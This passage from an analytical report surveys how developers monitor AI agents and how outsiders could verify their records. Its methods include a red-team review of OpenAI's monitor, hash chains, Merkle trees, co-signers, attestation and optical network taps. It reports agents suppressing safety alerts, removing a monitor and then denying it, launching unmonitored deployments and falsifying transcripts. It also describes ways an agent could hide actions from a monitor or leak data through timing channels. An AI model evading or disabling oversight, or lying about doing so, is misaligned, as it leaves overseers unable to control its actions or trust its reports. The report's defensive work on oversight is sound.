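*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate exercise in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks, from July 21 to August 11, looking for weaknesses in the monitor that watches OpenAI's internal agents. They could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered, and whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

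Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the best account of the coverage figures. The reviewers estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. The estimate covers traffic through one of OpenAI's main programming interfaces, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. It excludes agents on a separate research service because the reviewers could not work out how much traffic that service carried. Reinforcement learning runs were not covered when the exercise began, although staff told the reviewers that OpenAI had monitored some of them between March and June.

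"Eligible" means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. For internal Codex agents, the eligible share was 99.2 per cent, but the reviewers estimated that a single gap had left about 10 per cent of that eligible traffic unmonitored between May and July. Together, the estimates put actual coverage of Codex in those months at roughly 90 per cent. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the reviewers arrived and closed it during the exercise, but its size remains uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the necessary data.

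Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had said in March that less than 0.1 per cent of its coding-agent traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. The figures are for different months and may be based on different definitions of coverage, so the March statement may have been correct. Still, anyone relying on it would have expected the monitor to read almost all of the traffic.

The reviewers also found ways for agents to interfere with the monitor. The news broadcaster CNA reported that one method could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor, and that certain settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. Agents could also have delayed review indefinitely. The reviewers did not have the access to check whether any agent had done these things. Because the watched system could write to its monitor, the monitor was not an independent witness.

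Other results were better for OpenAI. The information the reviewers saw suggested that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2 per cent of requests. With a few minor exceptions, the monitor also received everything the agent had seen. The claim that an inside monitor has the full context therefore held up well for the traffic that reached it.

OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses in its production safeguards. Rein and Kaufman have not verified this. They also did not evaluate the expanded monitoring that OpenAI was building at the time, so their estimates describe the system as it was through July 21. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI escorted the reviewers on site and kept their work devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a short summary from which the company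 could remove sensitive material. The reviewers had no independent right to describe what it removed.

OpenAI is probably not unusual in having such flaws. METR (2026) describes a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which Rein found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in its risk report on the model Opus 4.6.

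These exercises are a good reason to let outsiders regularly test the monitors inside a developer's systems. They are a weaker reason to move the monitors elsewhere, because the reviewers found the flaws by reading code and settings that only the developer has.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the details. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to post on the workplace messaging service Slack. It eventually took these to cover safety alerts and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received an alert. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while adapting some software, then denied it when the user asked directly.

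OpenAI gave neither case the severity rating that immediately pages its security team, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The half-hour rule in the August plan is of little use in such cases because the half-hour period never begins.

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitor still covered the original agent but not the new deployment. So a developer that monitors every agent its staff start can still have gaps if those agents can start further workloads under weaker rules.

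The reasoning text was still valuable because it showed that both agents had considered whether the monitor should stay on, then convinced themselves that it should not. An outsider who saw only the changed software might have thought the agents removed the monitor by mistake. OpenAI does not yet know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have some tendency to evade it, and plans experiments to find out.

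In the meantime, the company has instructed its auto-review model to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a "monitoring safety case", a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to shut down workloads that fall short. Shutting them down by default seems sounder than relying on the auto-review model, because it does not depend on one model detecting another's attempt to disable monitoring. But it works only if agents cannot change the software that enforces it.

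### What the published figures leave out

Developers test offline monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do. GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge how well the monitoring works overall from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about these and other checks. As far as GovAI knows, no other developer has published anything on the subject.

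An attack leads to action only if the monitor covers the run, the software passes the transcript to a person, and that person escalates it. Suppose the monitor covers 85 per cent of activity, the software passes on 90 per cent of the attacks in it, and reviewers escalate 90 per cent of those. The overall chance is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 69 per cent. These numbers are invented, though 85 per cent is near the middle of the reviewers' range for OpenAI. A developer could truthfully publish either of the 90 per cent figures while nearly a third of attacks went without a response. The overall chance would be lower still if agents could choose to act where there was no monitoring.

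Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic does not report how many attacks get through. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently. This is reassuring only if employees notice subtle misconduct, but they may notice only the obvious kind.

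GovAI wants companies to publish each part of the calculation: the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also wants them to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble what a real agent would do. Outsiders could then multiply the shares themselves, though the figures would still come from the developer. An agent might also learn from detailed figures where monitoring is thin, which is an argument for giving some of them only to an outside reviewer.

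### When the reasoning reveals less

Much of the case for inside monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. *Monitorability* is the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's September article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was also significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths when the monitor had the full context.

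OpenAI says models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The company saw no evidence of secret reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the agent that removed a monitor and denied doing so was running on Astra, and nobody had told the agent to evade anything.

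Gizmodo reported that OpenAI responded by deploying Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. This can cover more runs and alert staff to problems sooner, but it cannot recover reasoning that the model did not write down. OpenAI has also released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report results on the same scale, which should at least make a further decline easier to notice.

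If the decline continues, inside monitors will have to rely more on commands, file changes and network traffic. The developer will still see more of these than anyone else, but outsiders can record some of them too, so the developer's advantage over an outside witness will be smaller.

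## The case for records that cannot be quietly rewritten

A developer that monitors its own agents also keeps the records, and anyone who doubts its account has to work from whatever it hands over. A partial remedy is for the developer to seal each record as soon as it exists and give the seal to an outsider, who doesn't need to watch anything live. If a dispute arises months later, the developer produces the record and the outsider checks whether it matches the seal.

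The seal is a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that lets people check later that the data haven't changed, without seeing the data now. This suits developers, who have reasons to keep transcripts private, because a 32-byte fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a transcript of several million tokens.

### Chaining the entries

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed size. The same data always give the same number, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. A hash chain applies the function to each new event together with the previous fingerprint:

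h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every event up to that point. Suppose an agent's log has three entries and somebody later edits the second. (The fingerprints in the table are invented, and much shorter than real ones.)

| Entry | Original event | Fingerprint | Event after the edit | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the customer list | a41c | Open the customer list | a41c |
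| 2 | Send it to an outside address | 7be0 | Send it to the manager | c852 |
| 3 | End the session | 19d6 | End the session | 5f03 |

An editor who changes the event but leaves the old fingerprints in place creates a mismatch at entry 2 that anyone can find by recalculating. If the editor also replaces the old fingerprints with recalculated ones, the log is consistent, and the edit can be detected only if an outsider received the original final fingerprint, 19d6, at the time and notices that the log now ends in 5f03.

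A hash chain that never leaves the company proves little to anyone outside it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator of an AI agent also runs its log, people still have to trust the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of CloudTrail, an Amazon service that lets customers check their cloud logs against fingerprints. Customers have to trust Amazon for this check, so it doesn't help them in a dispute with Amazon. Both proposals put fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold, though emailing them to a regulator every hour would serve much the same purpose. The interval matters because nobody outside can detect an edit made before the fingerprint is sent.

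### Destroying the keys

Some machines can't send fingerprints out continuously. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) addresses devices such as electronic wallets, which connect to a bank's computer only occasionally and might fall into an attacker's hands between connections.

In their scheme, the device and a trusted server start with a shared secret key, A(0). For each entry, the device uses its current key to calculate a tag on the latest fingerprint in the chain, and nobody can calculate that tag without the key. The device then hashes the key to make the next one, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds key 501 and can calculate later keys but not earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid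 tags. The server still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and will find the damage when the device next connects.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries written after the takeover, because the device will then log whatever the intruder wants. They also note that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes something physical, such as a paper printout. A device with a fast, reliable connection to the server doesn't need the scheme, since it can send each entry there immediately.

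An AI developer's computers do have such connections, but the developer usually has no outsider to whom it would willingly send the entries. The scheme helps somewhat, because each entry has its own encryption key, which depends on the type of entry. The server could let an inspector read network activity but not customer data, and the inspector could not change either. However, anyone who holds the first key can forge the entire log. If the developer and the holder of that key disagreed about what had happened, a third party could not tell which of them had changed the record.

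### From a chain to a tree

A chain is also awkward to check. To show that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the operator may have to supply most of the fingerprints after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records, whose fingerprints are A, B, D and F. Hashing A with B gives C, hashing D with F gives G, and hashing C with G gives a single fingerprint at the top, the tree head. To prove that the first record is in the log, the operator supplies only B and G, which form an *inclusion proof*. The reader hashes the record to get A, hashes A with B to get C, hashes C with G, and compares the result with the tree head. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

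A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains every record from an older version, in the same order. If the four-record log grows to eight, the new tree head is the hash of the old head and the head of the four new records. Someone who has the old and new tree heads needs only one more fingerprint, the head of the four new records, to check that the first four have not changed. Other log sizes can require a few more fingerprints.

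In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach designed a log whose untrusted operator must prove that an event is still there and that today's log agrees with yesterday's. Their version handled over 1,750 new events and 8,000 checks a second. They also stress that somebody has to request and check the proofs, because otherwise the operator can tamper freely with the log.

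Logs that cannot be quietly rewritten are in wide use. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the technique to the actions of AI agents, a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency now protects billions of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes another log that holds the fingerprints of published software packages for the programming language Go. Small projects can use the technique too. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a log to a working service in under 500 lines of code. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals complete agent sessions, treats only the combination of methods as new.

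A log like this would have helped the METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI. A published tree head normally comes with the number of entries. If OpenAI had sealed every transcript as a separate entry, the investigators would have known on the first day how small a fraction of the transcripts they had, and could have asked for a random sample by entry number. They would still have needed a search to find the transcripts about Hugging Face.

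But nothing in the mathematics makes a developer log a run. Go's tools compare a download with the public log, so a publisher who stays out of the log has trouble distributing anything. Nobody yet refuses to deal with an AI agent because its actions are missing from a log. Until somebody does, the protection against rewriting covers only what a developer chooses to log.

### Two histories

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the log, one with an embarrassing entry and one without, and show them to different people. Each version has valid proofs, and each reader sees a log that only ever grows. This is a *split view*, and the readers will discover it only if they compare tree heads.

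The usual remedy is to have outsiders compare them. People who build these logs call the outsiders witnesses, but "co-signers" is a better name here because they do much less than the witnesses in the rest of this discussion. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a co-signer receives each new tree head, checks the proof that it is consistent with the last one it signed, and adds its signature. It doesn't look at the entries, so it could co-sign a log of agent transcripts without seeing any confidential text, but it couldn't tell whether the agents were behaving.

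How many signatures should a reader ask for? Suppose there are n co-signers, f of them are dishonest, and readers accept a tree head only if k have signed it. Any two groups of k co-signers must share at least 2k − n members, and a shared member has signed both histories. An honest co-signer never does that, so every shared member must be dishonest. If

2k − n > f

there aren't enough dishonest co-signers for this, and two conflicting histories cannot both pass.

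If a log has seven co-signers, two of them dishonest, and requires five signatures, any two groups of five share at least 10 − 7 = 3 members, so at least one shared member is honest. An operator trying to get two histories signed can at best split the honest co-signers three and two, then add both dishonest signatures to each history. That gives five signatures and four, so only one history passes. A threshold of four would let both pass, while a threshold of six would let the two dishonest co-signers halt the log by refusing to sign.

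Möller worked through the same problem on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs. He found that k must be more than two-thirds of n for the log to withstand both split views and refusals, and that a group needs at least four members to tolerate one dishonest member.

Practice can be looser. On the same list, Dahlberg (2025) suggested that users of one log accept 8 signatures out of 15. Two groups of eight may have only one member in common, so an operator with a single compromised co-signer could get two histories accepted. Requiring 11 signatures would allow for four compromised co-signers. Möller nevertheless called the looser rule a reasonable start. The 15 co-signers are identical devices, and he thought they would be easiest to attack through their software updates, which could compromise all of them as easily as one. The formula takes f as given and does not estimate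 how likely f is to equal n.

The formula also assumes that everyone relies on the same co-signers. If a regulator trusts one set and a victim trusts an entirely different set, the operator can show a different history to each.

### Replaying a machine's log

None of this checks whether the logged conduct was right. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) added that check for networks of ordinary computers. Each machine is assigned several others as witnesses, and at least one of them must be honest if the machine is not. The machine keeps a hash chain of everything it sends and receives, and attaches a signed fingerprint to every message. The recipient passes the fingerprint to the sender's witnesses.

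From time to time, the witnesses request the machine's log and check it against the fingerprints they have collected. This exposes a machine that keeps two logs. They then feed the recorded inputs into their own copy of the correct software and compare its output with what the machine sent. A difference proves a fault, and anyone can verify the proof. If the machine doesn't respond, the witnesses can only treat it as suspect, because a slow network looks the same as a refusal.

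In one test, three machines in a shared email system pretended that a stored item didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, although the computer that had stored the item and the one looking for it were never online at the same time. With five witnesses for each machine, the checking raised average traffic in the email system from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A file server with two witnesses handled about a third as many requests as before, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. During short bursts, it recovered most of the lost speed by putting off the checks until quiet periods.

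Replay works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs, and language models usually generate text partly at random. Haeberlen and colleagues handle randomness in ordinary software by recording its source. For an agent, a developer could log the model's output as an outside input and replay only the software around it. The witnesses would then learn whether that software followed the model's instructions correctly, but not whether those instructions were appropriate.

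There is also no correct copy of an AI agent to compare it with. As Haeberlen and colleagues put it, PeerReview checks the letter of the rules, so conduct that breaks only the spirit of the rules will pass. In OpenAI's test, the agents that left each other messages through the package service might well have passed a replay of that service, at least until they took control of it, because its software accepted the messages.

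### Receipts for an agent's actions

In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) tries to use other models to supply the missing judgement. A wrapper around the agent's tools makes a signed receipt for each action, with the tool's name, the time, and fingerprints of the input and the result. Simpler models called audit agents compare the receipts with a written specification of what the agent may do. If something looks wrong, the system can make the agent explain itself, block its tools or pause it.

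Gupta's results table gives an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation across 150 test runs, against 21.8 for ordinary log monitoring. That is a 45 per cent improvement, but the text reports 12.4 per cent. The text and the table also give different figures for false alarms (under 7 per cent or 9 per cent) and for the time needed to stop the agent (about six seconds or 9.2). It would be unwise to rely on any of these figures.

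Gupta argues that the agent cannot act undetected because every action has to pass through the wrapper. This is Anderson's "always invoked" condition again, and it fails if the agent finds a way to act without the wrapper. The signing program also runs as a service on the local system, so an agent that gained administrator control of that machine might be able to sign any receipt.

### When the host is hostile

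*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host, the person or company that runs an agent for others, is hostile and already controls the machine. It cites developers who impersonated their own agents to make money. An agent that has taken over the server it runs on would be in a similar position to the host, so the method is relevant here too.

In VET, an agent has a public identity document that lists its model, its tools and a way to verify each. Every output comes with proofs for the steps that led to it. A reader checks each proof and whether the steps fit together. Grigor and colleagues prove that if the verification method for each component is sound, the combination is too, but only against attackers that every method can withstand.

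Most agents call a model over the internet, and for these Grigor and colleagues prefer *Web Proofs*. The host and an outside notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the model provider. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the host can read what passes over it. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the host later reveals whichever parts a reader needs. The model provider doesn't have to change anything.

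The first message took 16 to 77 per cent longer with a proof than without one, depending on the model. Later messages took longer still, because the host resends the whole conversation each time. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message it exceeded threefold for four of the five models they tested, and the worst was nearly eight times slower. For a trading agent that makes occasional decisions, 5.8 seconds is fine. A coding agent that takes hundreds of steps would need shorter conversations or a faster method.

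VET assures a reader that an output came from the declared model and tools. The host can still withhold outputs, delay them, or present an old proof as new. The reader also has to trust the notary and the model provider, and VET explicitly excludes the case in which the provider works with the host. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a model from another company, but it means VET does not cover OpenAI's situation in July, when one company supplied the models, ran the agents and held the records.

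### What attestation adds

Attestation partly covers that case. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrators cannot enter, and can sign a statement identifying the program. If the logger and its signing key are in such an area and the isolation holds, an agent with administrator control of the rest of the machine can't rewrite the logger or copy the key. A developer can also run the model this way, so that outsiders needn't take the developer's word for which model answered.

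Grigor and colleagues compare the cost of attestation with that of other ways to prove what a component of an agent did:

| Method | What the reader has to trust | Rough running time, where no proof = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attested model on the host's own machine | The chip maker and the isolated software | 1 to 1.3 |
| Attested relay between host and model provider | The same, plus the provider | About 1 |
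| Web Proof | The notary and the provider | 2 to 5 |
| Several machines repeat the work | An honest majority of them | 1 for each machine |
| Mathematical proof of the whole computation | Cryptography alone | 100 to 10,000 |

The last method would be the best if it were fast enough to use. A proof for a neural network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model, took about 15 seconds for each output.

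Attestation can also strengthen the other methods. Running the notary in an isolated area added only about 12 per cent to the time for a 32-message conversation. *Right to History* describes an earlier system that gave each computer in a group a small protected memory where entries could be added but not changed or removed. The group could then tolerate faults in up to half its members, instead of the usual third, because a faulty computer could no longer send conflicting accounts to different members.

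An isolated logger requires trust in the chip. Researchers have extracted secret keys from isolated areas before, and anyone with the key can sign a false statement about any program. The chip's statement also identifies the software but does not show that it is any good, and the logger can only record what the rest of the machine passes to it.

### False entries

The main objection to sealed records is that a seal preserves false entries as well as true ones. A hash chain would have sealed the false entries in the July transcripts moments after the agents wrote them, and any number of co-signers could have signed the tree head without noticing. Sealing might even have made things worse, because people would have trusted the transcripts more.

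The engineers who developed these methods knew that replaying a log can't reveal every fault. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replaying its log won't reveal the fault, because its software handled the false reading correctly. Finding the fault requires a reading from another station nearby, or a satellite image.

Their example also suggests answering the objection by moving the capture point away from the watched system. PeerReview does this for messages. A machine can't log a message as received without the sender's signature, and the sender expects a signed acknowledgement, so each side holds evidence about the other. Similarly, a package service or code-hosting site could sign a receipt for every request it got from an agent. The agent could still describe a request as harmless in its transcript, but the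 receipt would show what it actually requested. The notary in a Web Proof plays a similar role because it takes part in the connection and doesn't depend on the host's description of it.

Signed receipts work only where there is a second party to sign them, and there is none when an agent reasons or runs a command inside its own sandbox. The developer can at least record these events outside the sandbox. When the model runs on a different server from the agent's commands, a logger on the model's server can seal each piece of reasoning and each requested command before anything in the sandbox can change them. The command's result is harder to protect because it originates in the sandbox.

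The developer's staff also run the model's server, so they could alter an entry before sealing it. Attestation would make that harder. Those who don't want to rely on the developer's computers at all would put the recorder in a separate device.

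## The case for separate physical devices

One reason to use a separate device is that software isolation often fails, as it did when OpenAI's July agents reached the internet through the package service. A firewall or sandbox is a set of rules that a computer stores and enforces, so whoever takes control of the computer can change the rules.

A one-way optical link has no such rules to change. One end of the glass fibre has only a laser and the other has only a detector, so data can't travel back from the detector to the laser, even if an agent has full administrator rights at one end.

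Most of the detailed designs come from people working on how rival governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. That problem is harder because the cheater may own the data centre and have guards, engineers and perhaps a chip industry to help. An agent that controls every computer in the building still can't move a cable without persuading a person to do it, so a device that can withstand a government should also withstand an agent.

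### Why not build the witness into the chip?

AI chips already have security features, such as attestation, and no outside device can observe as much of a computation as the chip that performs it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which should give some assurance even if the others fail. One uses the AI chips' own security features. Two use separate devices, with network taps in one and sensors such as power meters in the other. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

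Baker and colleagues doubt that present AI chips are secure enough to report on themselves. Chip makers trade security for speed and rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products. The inspecting country may not trust the company that designed the chip. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware after manufacture, and replacing even four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The risk of such flaws is real, since Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for isolating and attesting code.

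A separate device avoids much of this because nobody buys it to train models. It can be slow and simple, it can come from a supplier the inspector trusts, and engineers can replace it without touching the AI chips. But it has to infer from outside what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates attestation on AI chips as needing more research before governments could rely on it, mainly because it did not yet cover work spread over several chips. The evidence for that limit comes from an earlier source, and NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will remove it.

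Baker and colleagues admit that separate security devices also have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Separation alone therefore does not make a device secure, so the better designs give each device as little to do as possible.

### The parts

The simplest part is the *passive optical tap*, or splitter. The most basic kind is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one crosses into the other. The traffic continues to its destination while a copy goes to a recorder. A splitter contains no transistors or software, and anyone with a microscope can check it. Stock exchanges already use taps to record their traffic, including Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store traffic.

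A one-way link like this is called a *data diode*. A careful design adds splitters so that the side with secrets can detect any light going the wrong way.

A *power meter* measures how much the chips are working, and an inspector compares that with the work the owner has declared. Suppose a chip can do at most 1,000 units of work an hour, and nobody gets more than half of that in practice. A declaration of 4,500 units then accounts for nine chip-hours. If the meter shows that the chips ran for ten, the inspector asks the owner about the tenth. Efficiency is hard to estimate, however, because according to Baker and colleagues, chips run at anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and the software. An inspector who assumes too much efficiency will accuse honest owners whose software is inefficient, while assuming too little leaves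 room for hidden work.

The *guarded machine* has no network connections except links that both sides control. It samples the recorded data and repeats the computation to check whether the declarations were true.

The designs also need seals and inspections, because a tap is useless if somebody runs another cable around it. Cameras and guards watch who enters and what they touch, and inspectors take randomly chosen parts to a laboratory. Seals can show that someone has opened a case, but no known seal is certain to defeat a capable state, so the designs don't rely on them alone.

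### One request, from the cable to the verdict

A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, combines most of these parts. Cankaya presents the paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, as a draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. The "prover", or *host*, owns the data centre, and the "verifier", or *inspector*, checks it.

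The host's AI chips sit in groups of a few hundred, and the only link between a group and the outside passes through a tap. A request to a model would go through the system like this:

1. The request enters over the tapped link and the model's answer leaves the same way, mixed in with file transfers, administrators' logins and other users' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets. It is a fixed circuit without software, and it can't tell where one request ends and the next begins.
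3. The hashes, which serve as commitments, leave over a fibre with a splitter, so the host and the inspector receive identical copies. Each side notes the time of arrival.
4. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The host stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of hashes contains.
6. At some later date, the inspector picks hashes at random and sends the list through a data diode into a guarded room in the host's building.
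7. The host supplies the matching traffic. Machines in the room check it against the hashes, reassemble the request, run the declared model on it again, and look for forbidden uses.
8. If all is well, the room releases only the list of hashes it checked.

The inspector never sees a prompt, an answer or a model, and the confidential data stay in the building. If the host can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a lie, a wrong setting or a technical fault.

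A separate device helps the witness mainly because of where it records. A tap on the cable records what crosses it, so if an agent falsified its transcript, as some did in July, any false entry about outside traffic would conflict with the tap's hashes. The tap would not help with commands that stayed inside the sandbox. Inspectors would also need the keys to any encrypted connection, which matters because agents normally encrypt what they send to another company's servers.

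### What else can leave by the same cable

Hashing the contents of packets doesn't deal with information hidden in their timing or in their headers, the labels that route them. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites an estimate that timing alone could carry about 82,000 hidden bits a second on a one-gigabit link. The proposed remedy is a "border patrol device" at the chokepoint. It holds packets for perhaps ten milliseconds, sends them on in order at full speed, and overwrites unused header fields with zeros.

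Some header fields have to be random, because an attacker who can predict them can hijack a connection. Neither side would let the other choose these numbers, so each side picks a number and sends a hash of it. The two sides reveal and combine their numbers only after both hashes have arrived, which prevents either side from predicting or steering the result.

A single chokepoint need not be a bottleneck, because text takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya estimates that 100,000 AI chips producing 200 million tokens a second would need about 400 gigabits a second, even with inefficient packaging, and devices costing a few thousand dollars can process twice that. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of a data centre's upfront cost. This figure assumes that total traffic on these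 links is at most about a hundred times what users' requests would generate, but what AI data centres actually send and receive is still an open question.

Data can also leave by routes that avoid the cable, such as radio signals and power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* concludes that affordable components could limit these routes to around kilobits per second for a rack or group of servers. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. Such a limit would protect well against the theft of a model but do little to stop an agent from sending a short list of commands.

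The border patrol device has a larger gap, which Cankaya acknowledges. It restricts what leaves but doesn't stop hidden instructions in what enters, because nobody can rewrite users' prompts in real time without changing their meaning. A host could therefore start undeclared work and would only have trouble getting the results out. The working paper suggests an optional check on the servers' memory. The inspector fills it with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces back within a time limit, which shows that nothing else is stored there. This would take tens of minutes for a group's main memory, and hours if it included the disks.

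### Two sides that both expect to be cheated

Nuclear inspectors have had a version of this problem for decades. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but the measurement could reveal the design, so the host won't accept an instrument that might leak it. The inspectors also won't trust a reading if the host might have altered the instrument.

One answer is to put the instrument behind a barrier that releases only a conclusion. Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET uses simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and software they wrote together, to analyse readings from a warhead, and it shows the inspector only "go" or "no go". TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single logical operation on a compressed radiation measurement. The guarded room in the AI design is a much larger barrier of the same type.

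Procedure matters as much as hardware. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read the logs of their devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. Baker and colleagues suggest reading power meters in data centres the same way, and would let the owner examine a random sample of the meters for hidden functions. An inspector who bugged even a few meters would risk being caught, because they couldn't predict which ones the owner would examine.

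The nuclear record is also a warning. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya reports that they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Modern AI chips are far more complicated than anything they attempted. Other researchers have hidden a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves no extra parts for an inspector to find.

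Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own chip instead of looking for one that both trust. Splitters would let each side see what the other's device receives and sends. The guarded room would contain at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All of them would get the same input, and nothing would leave the room until their outputs agreed. The only components that both sides must trust are simple optical ones.

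An inspector's machine might still hide a signal in the colour or timing of the light it sends out. To remove any such signal, the host can convert the light to an electrical signal and back into fresh light before it leaves the building. The host could alter the message during this conversion, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's machine, which compares it with the original. The inspector's machine can still leak one bit of information by either failing on purpose or continuing to work, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

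A computer fast enough to rerun a large model is too complicated for anyone to vouch for, so each side would use a small trusted computer to control a fast untrusted one. The small computer gives the fast one the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, then compares that answer with the fast computer's result. Even if the fast computer is corrupt, it can't fake a match because it hasn't seen the host's answer.

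### Three hundred samples

Recomputing everything would take a second data centre. Sampling is enough if the host wants to stay hidden, because a single exposed lie does the damage. Suppose the host misreports a share q of its work and the inspector recomputes k pieces at random. Each piece has a chance of 1 − q of being honest, so the chance of catching at least one lie is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With 1 per cent misreported and 300 pieces recomputed, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

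| Pieces recomputed | Chance of detection if 1 per cent is misreported | Chance of detection if 0.1 per cent is misreported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The total amount of work doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 samples work as well for a billion requests as for a million. But the inspector must choose the samples after the host has committed to its records, and in a way the host can't predict.

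Checks on a sample of a large fleet's requests can all pass and still miss a lot of prohibited work. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day and is checked with zero-knowledge proofs. These let the host prove that a computation was correct without showing anyone the data, and they might one day replace the guarded room. With an existing method and a fairly small model, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly five million requests a day.

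Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the July agents' actions. If each had been one request to this fleet, all on the same day, 11,000 random checks would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Recomputing any that were checked would have found nothing wrong, because the declared models had produced them. The guarded room would have had to detect the attack from its content.

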